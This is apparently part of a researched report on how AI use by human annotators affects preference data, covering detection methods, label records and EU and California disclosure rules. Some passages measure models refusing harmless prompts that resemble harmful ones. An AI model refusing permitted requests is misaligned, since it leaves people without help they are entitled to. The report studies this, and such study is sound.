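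Most of these signs appear only in written text. A contractor could ask a chatbot which response is better, wait a few minutes and then write the critique by hand, showing none of the signs. Another could choose the better response without help and have a chatbot polish the critique. The second contractor is more likely to be caught, even though their preference label is human.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. A spokesperson said Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which reprinted parts of the article.

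A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, reported sometimes choosing responses at random and sometimes picking the worst one on purpose. A "human" tag would be accurate for these labels, and a perfect AI detector would pass them. They also affect training differently from copied labels. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer Response 1 and an LLM judge picks it 90% of the time. If a tenth of the annotators chose at random, the share for Response 1 would fall to 59%. If they picked the response they liked less, it would fall to 58%, and if they copied the judge, it would rise to 63%. Filters that remove outlying scores, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, would catch some of the sabotage but tend to keep copied labels, because copies agree with one another.

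The testimony is good evidence that AI use and dismissals occur, but weak evidence of how often. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, and Mercor's statement confirms that the company enforces a ban. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. If that meant 50 people out of 5,000, 1% were caught. If reviewers catch only one user in ten, the true share would be 10%, and if half of those caught were also innocent, it would be 5%. The quotation is consistent with all three figures. People who talk to a reporter are not a random sample of contractors, and a dismissal doesn't show how many AI-made labels the person had already submitted.

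### Rates measured in written tasks

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to detect ChatGPT use, with 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier flagged 21 of 46 new summaries at a 50% probability threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals stretch from 20% to 61%.

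The classifier was about 99% accurate on test summaries, whereas GPTZero recognised only 6 of 10 summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to the same task and on text that people had certainly written. Keystroke records also supported its results. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier classified all five as human-written.

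*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) found a similar rate in data collected a few weeks after the first study. Between 33% and 35% of 161 workers on the crowdwork platform Prolific seemed to have used an LLM for the same kind of summary. A second experiment, with 720 workers, tested ways to discourage LLM use. Estimated use was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use LLMs and showed the abstract as an image. Just asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference.

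Workers' own reports missed much of the use. Strict behavioural checks identified 31 of the 720 workers as LLM users, and only 11 of those admitted it. Another 31 admitted use that the checks had missed, which brings the total who admitted it to 42. Capture-recapture, a method that estimates a population from the overlap between two samples, gives 31 × 42 / 11, or about 118 users, which is 16% of the workers. This assumes that the two lists are independent and contain no mistakes. If so, each list missed most of the users. Contractors who could be dismissed have even less reason to be honest than these workers, who were not risking a long-term job. A ban can therefore reduce AI use while making the remaining "human" tags harder to check.

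A more recent survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), questioned 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect free text, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from an LLM. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had probably run more studies. These figures count researchers, not responses, so someone who noticed one such response counts as much as someone who noticed 500. Researchers worried about the problem may also have been more likely to take part.

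The most common signs were writing style and fast completion. Of the 44 researchers, 64% mentioned each of these, and only five had used automated detectors. More than half excluded suspect responses and about a quarter kept them with a flag, but 14% included them without special treatment. Some datasets described as human therefore contain responses that the people who collected them believed were AI-written. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

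These figures all concern written text, so the 33% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for preference labels, where the rate could be much lower or higher. Summarising an abstract takes several minutes, and the temptation to use a chatbot is strong because it can do it in seconds. Choosing between two responses takes one click, and an annotator in a hurry can click without consulting anything, as the fourth contractor did. But comparing two long answers or two pieces of code carefully is slow, and a chatbot can do that too. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicts that LLM use will spread to multiple-choice tasks if it hasn't already.

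### When annotators see a model's suggestions

Some projects, such as Skywork's, allow AI help. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested what happens when annotators see a model's suggestions before they decide. In the experiment, 410 people read excerpts from community conversations and marked which themes applied, making more than 7,000 annotations. The main set was about health and vaccination in New York and had 20 themes, such as the influence of family or mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

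One group worked unaided. Three others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's suggestions chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's suggestions chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
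| GPT-4's average F1 score against the resulting labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

Annotators took longer with the suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked how useful the suggestions were. They felt more confident with the suggestions but failed simple comprehension questions about as often as before.

The majority of unaided labellers left out 60% of GPT-4's suggestions, while the majority of assisted labellers left out only 13–19%. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed the majority's choice in more than two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed with GPT-4. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably weaken the effect. The unaided group applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts, while the group that saw a plain list applied it to 19. Someone analysing the second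 group's labels would reach a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the people had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions. A developer who used such labels to decide whether a judge could replace people would partly be measuring how readily people accept the judge's suggestions.

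Using a different model for the suggestions might not solve this. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with a score of 0.62, so the two models' labels were more similar to each other than to those of unaided people.

The size of the effect may not carry over to preference labels. With 20 themes to choose from, a suggestion can remind people of something they overlooked, so some of the change may have been an improvement. Choosing between two responses leaves less to overlook. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists may be less easily swayed. But a weaker effect would still matter. In the length example, the judge favours longer answers 20 points more often than people do. If annotators gave way to the judge in two-thirds of disagreements, the measured difference would shrink to about 7 points, and correcting the judge's labels by that amount would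 leave about 13 points of bias.

### Detecting a judge from its scores

If annotators submit only scores, a detector has nothing to examine except the scores and the responses. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, investigated whether that is enough. They took four human-labelled datasets, including HelpSteer3, and collected judgments of the same kinds of material from 20 LLMs. For pairs of responses, their detector works as follows:

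1. The software measures each response's length, vocabulary, readability, sentence complexity and use of hedging words, then calculates the differences between the two responses.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, compares the responses on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.
3. A classifier combines these features with the submitted score and estimates how strongly they point to an LLM.
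4. The software adds up these estimates for a group of judgments and flags the group if the total is high enough.

The first set of features helps reveal habits such as favouring long or complex answers. The second helps because LLM judges share some biases, so a score that closely follows Qwen's assessment suggests that another LLM produced it. Detectors that read the scores and responses as plain text missed these connections. On groups of four HelpSteer3 judgments, they had F1 scores of about 50–55%, compared with up to 74% for the new detector.

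The F1 score was 63.9% for a single HelpSteer3 judgment and 85.0% for a group of 16. Random guessing would score about 50% if half the groups came from LLMs.

The length example shows why grouping helps. An honest annotator chooses the longer answer 50% of the time, and one who copies the judge chooses it 70% of the time. A developer could count how often each annotator chooses the longer answer and flag anyone who reaches a threshold.

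| Choices examined | Longer answers needed for a flag | Copiers flagged | Honest annotators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 16 | 10 | 82% | 23% |
| 100 | 60 | 99% | 3% |

The expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of choices, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. If every HelpSteer3 judgment provided independent evidence and the detector made both kinds of error equally often, a detector that scored 63.9% on one judgment would score about 92% on 16. The actual score was 85.0%, which suggests that the judgments in a group repeat some of the same evidence.

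Collecting more choices does not reduce false flags when an honest person has the same tastes as the judge. Someone who sincerely chooses the longer answer 65% of the time has a 69% chance of being flagged after 16 choices and about an 87% chance after 100. The extra data measure the person's taste more precisely, but that taste is not evidence that they used AI.

Detection also depends on how much detail the developer keeps in the labels. When Li and colleagues merged all the negative HelpSteer3 scores into one value and all the positive scores into another, the F1 score fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Reward models often train only on which response won, so a dataset that records only that may be nearly useless for this test. F1 scores were above 99% on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in which annotators rated each response on five qualities.

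That near-perfect score fell to as low as 66.9% when the AI judgments came from a mixture of models, which is probably closer to what a crowd of annotators would use. Judgments from models that people rate highly on Arena were harder to detect. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so judgments from current ones may be even harder to detect.

The detector also classifies each group as coming entirely from a person or entirely from an LLM. An annotator who consults a chatbot on one pair in four produces, on average, only a quarter of the signal of a group judged entirely by an LLM. Under the same square-root rule, the developer would need 16 times as many judgments to detect it equally well, or 256 instead of 16. The detector's training examples of human judgments came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3. If some HelpSteer3 annotators broke the rule against using LLMs, some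 of those examples are AI judgments labeled as human.

### Comparing annotators with one another

Peer prediction, a technique from economics, scores people by how well their answers match those of others. It requires neither a trained detector nor known right answers. The simplest version counts agreements, which fails when many annotators use the same chatbot, because they then agree with one another more than honest people do. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with this by measuring what annotators have in common beyond an LLM's labels:

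1. The developer has an LLM label the pairs.
2. The software picks a pair that an annotator has labelled and checks whether a randomly chosen colleague gave the same answer. Agreement earns a point.
3. It then finds another pair that the colleague labelled and to which the LLM gave the same label as the first. If the colleague's answer there matches the annotator's answer to the first pair, the annotator loses a point.
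4. It repeats this for many pairs and averages the results.

For a choice between two answers, the expected score is

P(agree on the same pair) − P(agree on different pairs with the same LLM label)

In an invented dataset, an LLM chooses A for half the pairs and B for the rest. On half of the pairs where it chooses A, 90% of people also choose A, and on the other half only 30% do. The same percentages agree with the LLM where it chooses B. The table compares the score with one that ignores the LLM's labels and subtracts the agreement between labels on any two different pairs, which is 50% in every row.

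| Annotators compared | Agree on the same pair | Score ignoring the LLM | Agree on different pairs with the same LLM label | Score using the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest people | 70% | 20 points | 52% | 18 points |
| Two people copying the LLM | 100% | 50 points | 100% | 0 points |
| One of each | 60% | 10 points | 60% | 0 points |

The two copiers score highest if the method ignores the LLM's labels, but they score 0 if it accounts for them, because those labels explain all their agreement. The honest pair keep most of their score because they also notice something the LLM missed. An annotator who chose at random would score 0, and one who always picked the answer they liked less would score −18 against an honest colleague. The method could catch someone like the fourth contractor, as well as people who copy.

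The example assumes that the copiers' LLM gives the same labels as the developer's. In practice, the copiers and the developer may use different models, and even one model can give different labels on different runs. The strongest guarantee in the paper requires the developer's labels to account for nearly all of the connection among the copied labels and between those labels and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested five LLMs and found that this condition generally does not hold, even when the same model supplied both sets of labels.

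A weaker condition did hold when the models matched. After accounting for the developer's LLM labels, honest annotators' labels had more in common with each other than with an LLM's, and more than the labels from two LLM runs had with each other. This condition is enough to ensure that the method favours honest work over simple cheating, in which people answer some pairs honestly and copy or guess the rest. It is not enough when people form their own view and then combine it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues consider this complicated and impractical for cheaters. But annotators do something similar when they read both responses, see a suggestion and sometimes defer to it.

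They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers from Miranda and colleagues' project, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores better than a randomly chosen cheater, which is 0.5 for a method that does no better than chance.

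The new method's AUC averaged 0.85, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.70. It was also more consistent as the mix of cheaters varied. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds for each method, the new method's AUC was 0.77 or lower, while every alternative's was 0.45 or lower, so in those crowds the alternatives ranked cheaters above honest people more often than not. Older methods worked well when few annotators copied an LLM, or when those who did each used a different one, because the cheaters stood out from the crowd.

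A developer who doesn't know which chatbot people are using can calculate the score with several and keep the lowest. Labelling half the pairs with the LLM was usually enough to beat the same method without the LLM's labels. Zhang and colleagues limit the method to tasks where human judgment is the standard. If LLMs were much more accurate than people, the method could reward people for sharing the same mistakes.

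Some real annotators in the test scored below the average cheater. They may have had difficult pairs, or they may have been cheating too, since the test counted everyone in the original dataset as honest.

### What errors mean for honest annotators

The number of honest annotators a detector would wrongly flag depends on its false-positive rate (the share of honest annotators it flags) and on how many annotators use AI. A developer can't work out this number from an F1 score or AUC alone. Suppose a detector flags 85% of annotators who copy from AI and 15% of those who don't. On equal numbers of each, its F1 score would be 85%, the same as the HelpSteer3 result for groups of 16. The table shows how many of 1,000 annotators it would flag correctly and incorrectly.

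| Annotators who use AI | AI users flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 90% |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| 300 | 255 | 105 | 29% |

A stricter threshold flags fewer honest annotators but misses more AI users. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.85 catches about 43% of AI users at a 5% false-positive rate and about 20% at 1%. With 100 AI users among 1,000 annotators, the 1% setting would flag about 20 of them and 9 honest annotators. Almost a third of those flagged would therefore be honest, and about 80 AI users would go undetected.

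Repeated testing increases the chance that an honest contractor will be wrongly flagged. With an independent 1% risk every week, the chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 41%. If the errors come from a person's taste or writing style, they are not independent, and the same people will be flagged repeatedly. Mercor says it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, so an honest contractor's risk of removal depends on what counts as confirmation. A mistaken accusation is also harder to answer when reviewers withhold their reasons.

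Discarding all labels from flagged annotators can distort the data, even if nobody has used AI. Suppose half the annotators sincerely choose the longer answer 65% of the time and the other half choose it 35% of the time, for an overall rate of 50%. The 100-choice test from the length example would remove about 87% of the first group and almost none of the second. The remaining labels would favour the longer answer less than 40% of the time. A developer who used them to correct a judge would overcorrect and teach the reward model to prefer short answers.

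Peer prediction risks flagging a different group, people with unusual tastes, because they have less in common with their colleagues. Under Coyne's authority model, where annotators represent a population, developers would have good reason to keep those people's labels.

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge individuals can still help to estimate how many annotators use AI. If it flags a share s of them, the estimate is

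(s − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the second row of the table, the detector flags 220 of 1,000 people, so the estimate is (22% − 15%) / (85% − 15%), or 10%, which is correct. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* used a similar adjustment for one of its estimates.

The estimate of AI use is sensitive to the test's false-positive rate, which the developer would have to measure on people known to be working without AI. Testing 200 annotators under supervision would narrow that rate only to between about 10% and 20%, so the estimate of AI use could be anywhere from 3% to 16%. Measuring the false-positive rate to within one percentage point would take about 4,900 supervised annotators, more than three-quarters of the number who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference.

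## Documentation practice and disclosure law

Developers who immediately record how each label was made don't have to infer it later from the scores. Some researchers now keep very detailed records of individual labels, but public records are less complete for whole datasets and least complete for finished models. Laws in the European Union and California require developers who offer models there to publish some information about their training data, but neither law requires a record for each label.

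### Labels that can be recomputed

When an LLM judge compares two answers, developers usually store its verdict and sometimes its stated reasons. Calling the judge again may produce the same verdict without showing what it depended on. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, split the judgment into smaller steps and store the result of each. Their labels concern safety, where the choice is often between answering a sensitive request and refusing it. The method works as follows:

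1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assigns the prompt one of ten topics and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions.
2. The same model answers four yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is a refusal.
3. Eight written rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.
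4. The software prefers the response with the better verdict. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule covers one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

In the first pair in the dataset, the user supplies a passage and asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response discusses the contrast and the other declines to analyse legal advertising. The model classed the topic as benign, the first response as substantive and the second as a refusal. Under the rules, the first counts as helpful compliance and the second as an unjustified refusal, so the first ranks higher. Someone who disagrees with the label can object specifically to the topic classification, the description of a response, the rule or the ranking.

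The last two steps need no language model, so anyone with the stored attributes, the rules and the ranking can recompute the label. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 481 selected pairs and got the same 465 labels, along with 11 ties and 5 pairs the rules did not fully cover. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to confirm that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same response.

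The records also tie each set of prompt attributes to how the model produced it. The software computes one hash from the exact prompt and another from the full configuration, including the instructions, the model revision and the software versions. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the underlying text changes, so a later run with different settings cannot silently reuse old results. Lyu and Rahmani do not assume that a repeated run would give identical output, so they treat the stored attributes as the record.

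They were less thorough with a second set of labels, for which Llama judged responses directly. For these labels, they kept the verdicts but only hashes of the full outputs. People can use a hash to confirm that a copy is genuine, but they can't recover a lost original from it.

### Why a reproducible label can be wrong

Recomputing a label checks the rules and the ranking, but not the attributes. Suppose a user writes, "For my chemistry class, explain why mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous." The topic is sensitive, the purpose is educational and the user is not asking how to do anything. With those attributes, the rules rank an explanation above a refusal. If the model wrongly marks the prompt as a request for step-by-step instructions, the rules classify the explanation as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, which reverses the label. Recomputing the label from the same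 attributes repeats the error.

The model made this kind of error fairly often. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's attributes with the raters' most common answers, leaving out ties and outputs that the software could not read. For step-by-step instructions, the model matched the raters on 139 of 182 prompts, and in all 43 mismatches it marked a request for instructions where most raters did not. For educational purpose, it matched them on 135 of 172 prompts, and in 36 of the 37 mismatches it marked a purpose where most raters did not. The raters often disagreed with one another about both attributes, so some of these cases may be matters of interpretation. Lyu and Rahmani did not check the descriptions of responses or any finished labels.

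For eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused to fill in the form and offered support instead. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. The overall success rate was 96%, so the researchers would have missed this large gap in one subject if they had recorded only the successes.

The choice of model also affects the labels. When Lyu and Rahmani replaced Llama's prompt attributes with those from GLM-4.5-Air, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared. With Mistral Large, 396 stayed the same, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. A record naming only the rules would therefore be incomplete, although these changes don't show which model was right.

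The order of the questions also affected the labels. In an earlier version, Llama classified the prompt again with each response, and for 291 of the 481 pairs it gave the same prompt different attributes depending on the response. Classifying each prompt once, without any response, reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

To see whether this affected training, the researchers used DPO to train two versions of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, on the same pairs, one with the old labels and one with the new. They tested the model on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 45.2% of them before training, 43.8% after training on the old labels, and 40.8% after training on the new ones. On 655 toxic prompts, the two trained versions refused at nearly the same rate, about 85%. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot help", so the counts don't show whether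 the answers were useful or safe.

Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that they have not tested whether these records help human auditors find more errors. The method suits Coyne's extension model, where labels apply the designers' own policy, because explicit rules make that policy easy to inspect and dispute. But if a label is supposed to show what a community prefers, being able to recompute it adds little, because the rules still come from the designers.

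### Dataset records

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, a standard set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains and how its creators collected it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research project, later audited the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Both efforts document whole datasets, so a dataset could have a good datasheet and still have no record of who judged a particular pair of responses.

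The published descriptions of three preference datasets include different information about the judgments. Skywork's dataset has two rows because its gold and silver labels came from different processes.

| Labels | Who or what judged | Instructions | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five people per pair | Guidelines from the designers | Manual review by vendors and researchers |
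| Skywork, gold | People, with optional help from LLMs that the paper names | A model-written guideline for each pair | A person decided each label |
| Skywork, silver | Several LLMs, shown similar gold pairs | A model-written guideline for each pair | No person decided individual labels |
| Lyu and Rahmani | One LLM at a stated revision, with eight rules | Printed in full | Six people checked prompt attributes, but no labels |

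HelpSteer3-Preference's human annotators are also harder to trace than the LLM. NVIDIA's sample records have no identifier linking one annotator's choices across pairs, so later users can't estimate that annotator's reliability or test all of their choices together for signs of AI use.

Naming an AI judge is not always enough to identify it. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used AI-labelled dataset, but "GPT-4" has referred to several versions. In the preference-leakage experiments, switching to another model from the same family changed the scores considerably.

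### How datasets inherit from one another

Many datasets reuse parts of earlier ones, so the description of the latest may leave out decisions made several datasets earlier. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct these connections for 83 popular datasets used in post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant. The information was scattered across papers, repository pages and blogs, so they used language models to read the documentation and identify each dataset's sources. The software then traced those sources in the same way until it reached datasets that had no known source or dated from before 2020.

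For every connection, the system stored the source, how the new dataset used it, a confidence rating and the supporting evidence. People reviewed the low-confidence connections. The resulting map contains 430 datasets and 971 connections.

The map showed a lot of accidental repetition. Some developers had combined a dataset with a larger one that already included it. In open-instruct-v1, a collection of instructions and answers, 46.5% of the content was redundant, counting only exact matches. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1%.

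Li and colleagues also found benchmark test questions in 19 of the datasets. A mathematics dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark. Its creators had not deliberately included the benchmark, but the questions were already in the sources they used. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-Math partly because it had seen the questions before.

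Most of the study's examples are collections of questions and answers, but the same thing can happen to preference labels. Suppose a developer combines a dataset of 2,000 AI labels with another of 5,000 labels that already includes them. The 2,000 labels appear twice, which gives them a weight of 2 and makes them 57% of the training data (4,000 of 7,000) instead of 40%. If they all came from one judge, its biases would have more influence than the developer intended.

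Removing duplicates would fix this example, but the text alone doesn't always show where a label came from. If the same pair appears in two datasets with the same preference, one team may have copied the label from the other, or two groups of people may have judged the pair independently, which would provide more evidence. A tracing system that relies on documentation can't distinguish these cases if neither team documented what it did.

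### What the laboratories disclose

Records of the datasets behind commercial models are harder to find. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the developers selected annotators, how much preference data they collected, whether they filtered it and how they used it. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete answer that met the standards of open science).

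High-quality information about preference data was available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described about 40 contractors, gave their demographics and linked to their instructions. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its early work. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and named the public datasets it had added. These included SHP, the collection of Reddit comments that made chatbots worse in the fixed-budget experiments.

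Later documents disclose mixing but give few details. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described adding synthetic comparisons about one kind of false statement to the reward model's training data. For Qwen 2, Alibaba reported that people ranked some responses and that a reward model later chose the best and worst of the policy's own responses to make new pairs. Alibaba did not give the volume of human preference data. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions a combination of human-generated data from vendors and synthetic data but does not give the proportions.

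Chalkidis found that the 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 did not explain whether or how the developers used human-collected data. Someone with only these documents could not tell whether a bias in either model was more likely to come from annotators or an AI judge.

Chalkidis mentions several possible causes of the decline: industrial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and agents, the growing use of AI feedback, and companies having nothing new to report about human feedback. Chalkidis also argues that leaving out the annotators hides the work of people the models depend on, many of them in poorer countries.

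The survey covers only documents that companies published up to August 2025, and the grades reflect one researcher's reading. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a company keeps excellent records of every label without disclosing them or has lost track of its older data.

### The European Union's template

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The form covers every stage of training, including alignment, and puts AI and human feedback in different sections.

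| Source of preference data | Section of the template | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels that the company creates or commissions | Synthetic data (2.5) | The name of the AI model if it is on the market, or other information about it if not |
| Labels from people whom the company commissions | Other sources (2.6) | A narrative description |
| Public preference datasets | Public datasets (2.1) | A name and link for large datasets, a general description of others |
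| Private datasets from third parties, without a licence from rightsholders | Private datasets (2.2.2) | A name if the dataset is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data from users' interactions with the company's AI models | User data (2.4) | Whether the company used it, and what type of data it was |

The template's section on synthetic data gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example, and its section on other sources covers "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider". A company that follows the template therefore has to disclose whether it used each kind of feedback, which is more than Chalkidis found disclosed in some recent reports. It must also name any commercially available model it used as a judge and link to that model's own summary if there is one. Readers might then learn what kind of data the judge was trained on, which is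 relevant to preference leakage.

However, the European Commission states that the template does not require the exact mix of sources, so the company does not have to disclose how much of its feedback came from people and how much from AI. Companies report the total amount of text in one of three broad ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Two models could therefore have identical summaries even if AI produced 1% of the labels for one and 99% for the other.

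The rule for public datasets also lets important preference data go unnamed. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the company used. If a company trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. A collection of 26 million preference pairs, each about 1,000 tokens long, would be one of the largest preference datasets in the world but contain only 26 billion tokens, so the company could cover it with a general description. The same rule would apply if AI models had supplied the labels, because the template puts public synthetic datasets in the section on public data.

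AI-assisted labels are also hard to classify under the template. Skywork's gold labels would presumably count as data from commissioned people, even though those people could consult several chatbots. The section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", so an AI filter that keeps some human labels and discards others might count as cleaning, although it can change which preferences a reward model learns. It is less clear what a company should report if the filter also reverses labels.

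The summary's purpose helps explain these gaps. The Commission designed it mainly to help people exercise legal rights, such as those under copyright and data protection law, not to trace errors in preference labels. The Commission also mentions researchers who want to study the data's limitations, and customers who want to know whether a company trained its model on another model's output.

The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. If a company can't recover some information about an older model despite its best efforts, it must identify and justify the gap. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

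### California's law and the xAI case

California passed a training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026, and the law also covers systems released since 2022. The law lists 12 topics for a high-level summary, including the datasets' sources and size, any cleaning or processing, and the dates of collection.

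Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data while developing the system. A developer that used an AI judge for a few hundred safety comparisons could give the same answer as one that used AI to write and label nearly all its post-training data. The European template also requires information about the model that produced the data.

OpenAI's disclosure under the law groups its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The disclosure confirms that OpenAI uses both human and synthetic sources, but its categories are too broad to separate preference labels from other training data. For example, a human trainer might have written answers, compared them, or both. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has also published a disclosure with broad categories. CAIDP's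 *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy organisation that supports the law, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its later filings, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also claims that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property.

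California replied that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The state compares the summaries to factual information about any other product, which can help people choose between AI systems and understand where the systems' biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the page for a brief that this free-speech organisation filed in support of the law, makes a similar argument. It adds that large technology companies control information that the public needs, and that the law does not seem to place an undue burden on xAI's speech.

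The trade-secret objection is stronger for some facts about labels than for others. The exact weight on each source, or a set of instructions that took months to refine, could help a competitor copy a training method. Learning only that a company used both people and an AI judge seems less likely to help. The judge's name is an intermediate case, since it reveals part of the method but also lets outsiders look for shared biases. The European template requires the name but protects the proportions and details of how companies curate their data.

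The dispute in California is partly about how general a summary can be. The law's 12 topics are open-ended, so the state's assurance that it wants only high-level information doesn't settle how much detail the law requires. At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

In March, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The appeals court is reviewing only that refusal. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in force and the main constitutional questions are unresolved.

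The case concerns what companies must publish. Whatever the courts decide, a company can keep detailed records of its labels for its own use or show them to an auditor in confidence.

### A record for one preference pair

If an LLM judge had also compared the two Python responses that three annotators scored −2, a record of the pair could look like the one below. The human scores, the prompt's origin and the rules about tools are real, and the other entries are invented. The last column shows whether the developer needs each field to correct the judge's bias, weight the labels or audit them.

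| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Pair identifier and hash of the text | P-0417, with hash | All three, to match labels and find duplicates |
| Origin of the prompt, and changes | ShareGPT; earlier replies replaced | Audit |
| Writers of the responses | Model A, version 2; Model B, version 1 | Correction if the writers differ between sets; audit |
| Each human score, with a pseudonym | H12: −2; H48: −2; H301: −2 | Correction; weighting by annotator; audit |
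| Help for the annotators | Web search allowed; LLM tools forbidden; no suggestions shown | Correction; audit |
| AI judge and version | Judge J, version 3 | Correction; weighting by source; audit |
| Judge's probability for Response 1, in each order | 81% when first; 73% when second | Correction; audit |
| Instructions | Annotator guide 4; judge prompt 7 | Correction; audit |
| Human-labelled examples shown to the judge | None | Correction; audit |
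| Chance of being sent to people | 10%, chosen at random | Correction; audit |
| Subject | Code | Correction by group; audit |
| Training round | 2 | Audit |
| Later checks or changes to the label | None | Audit |
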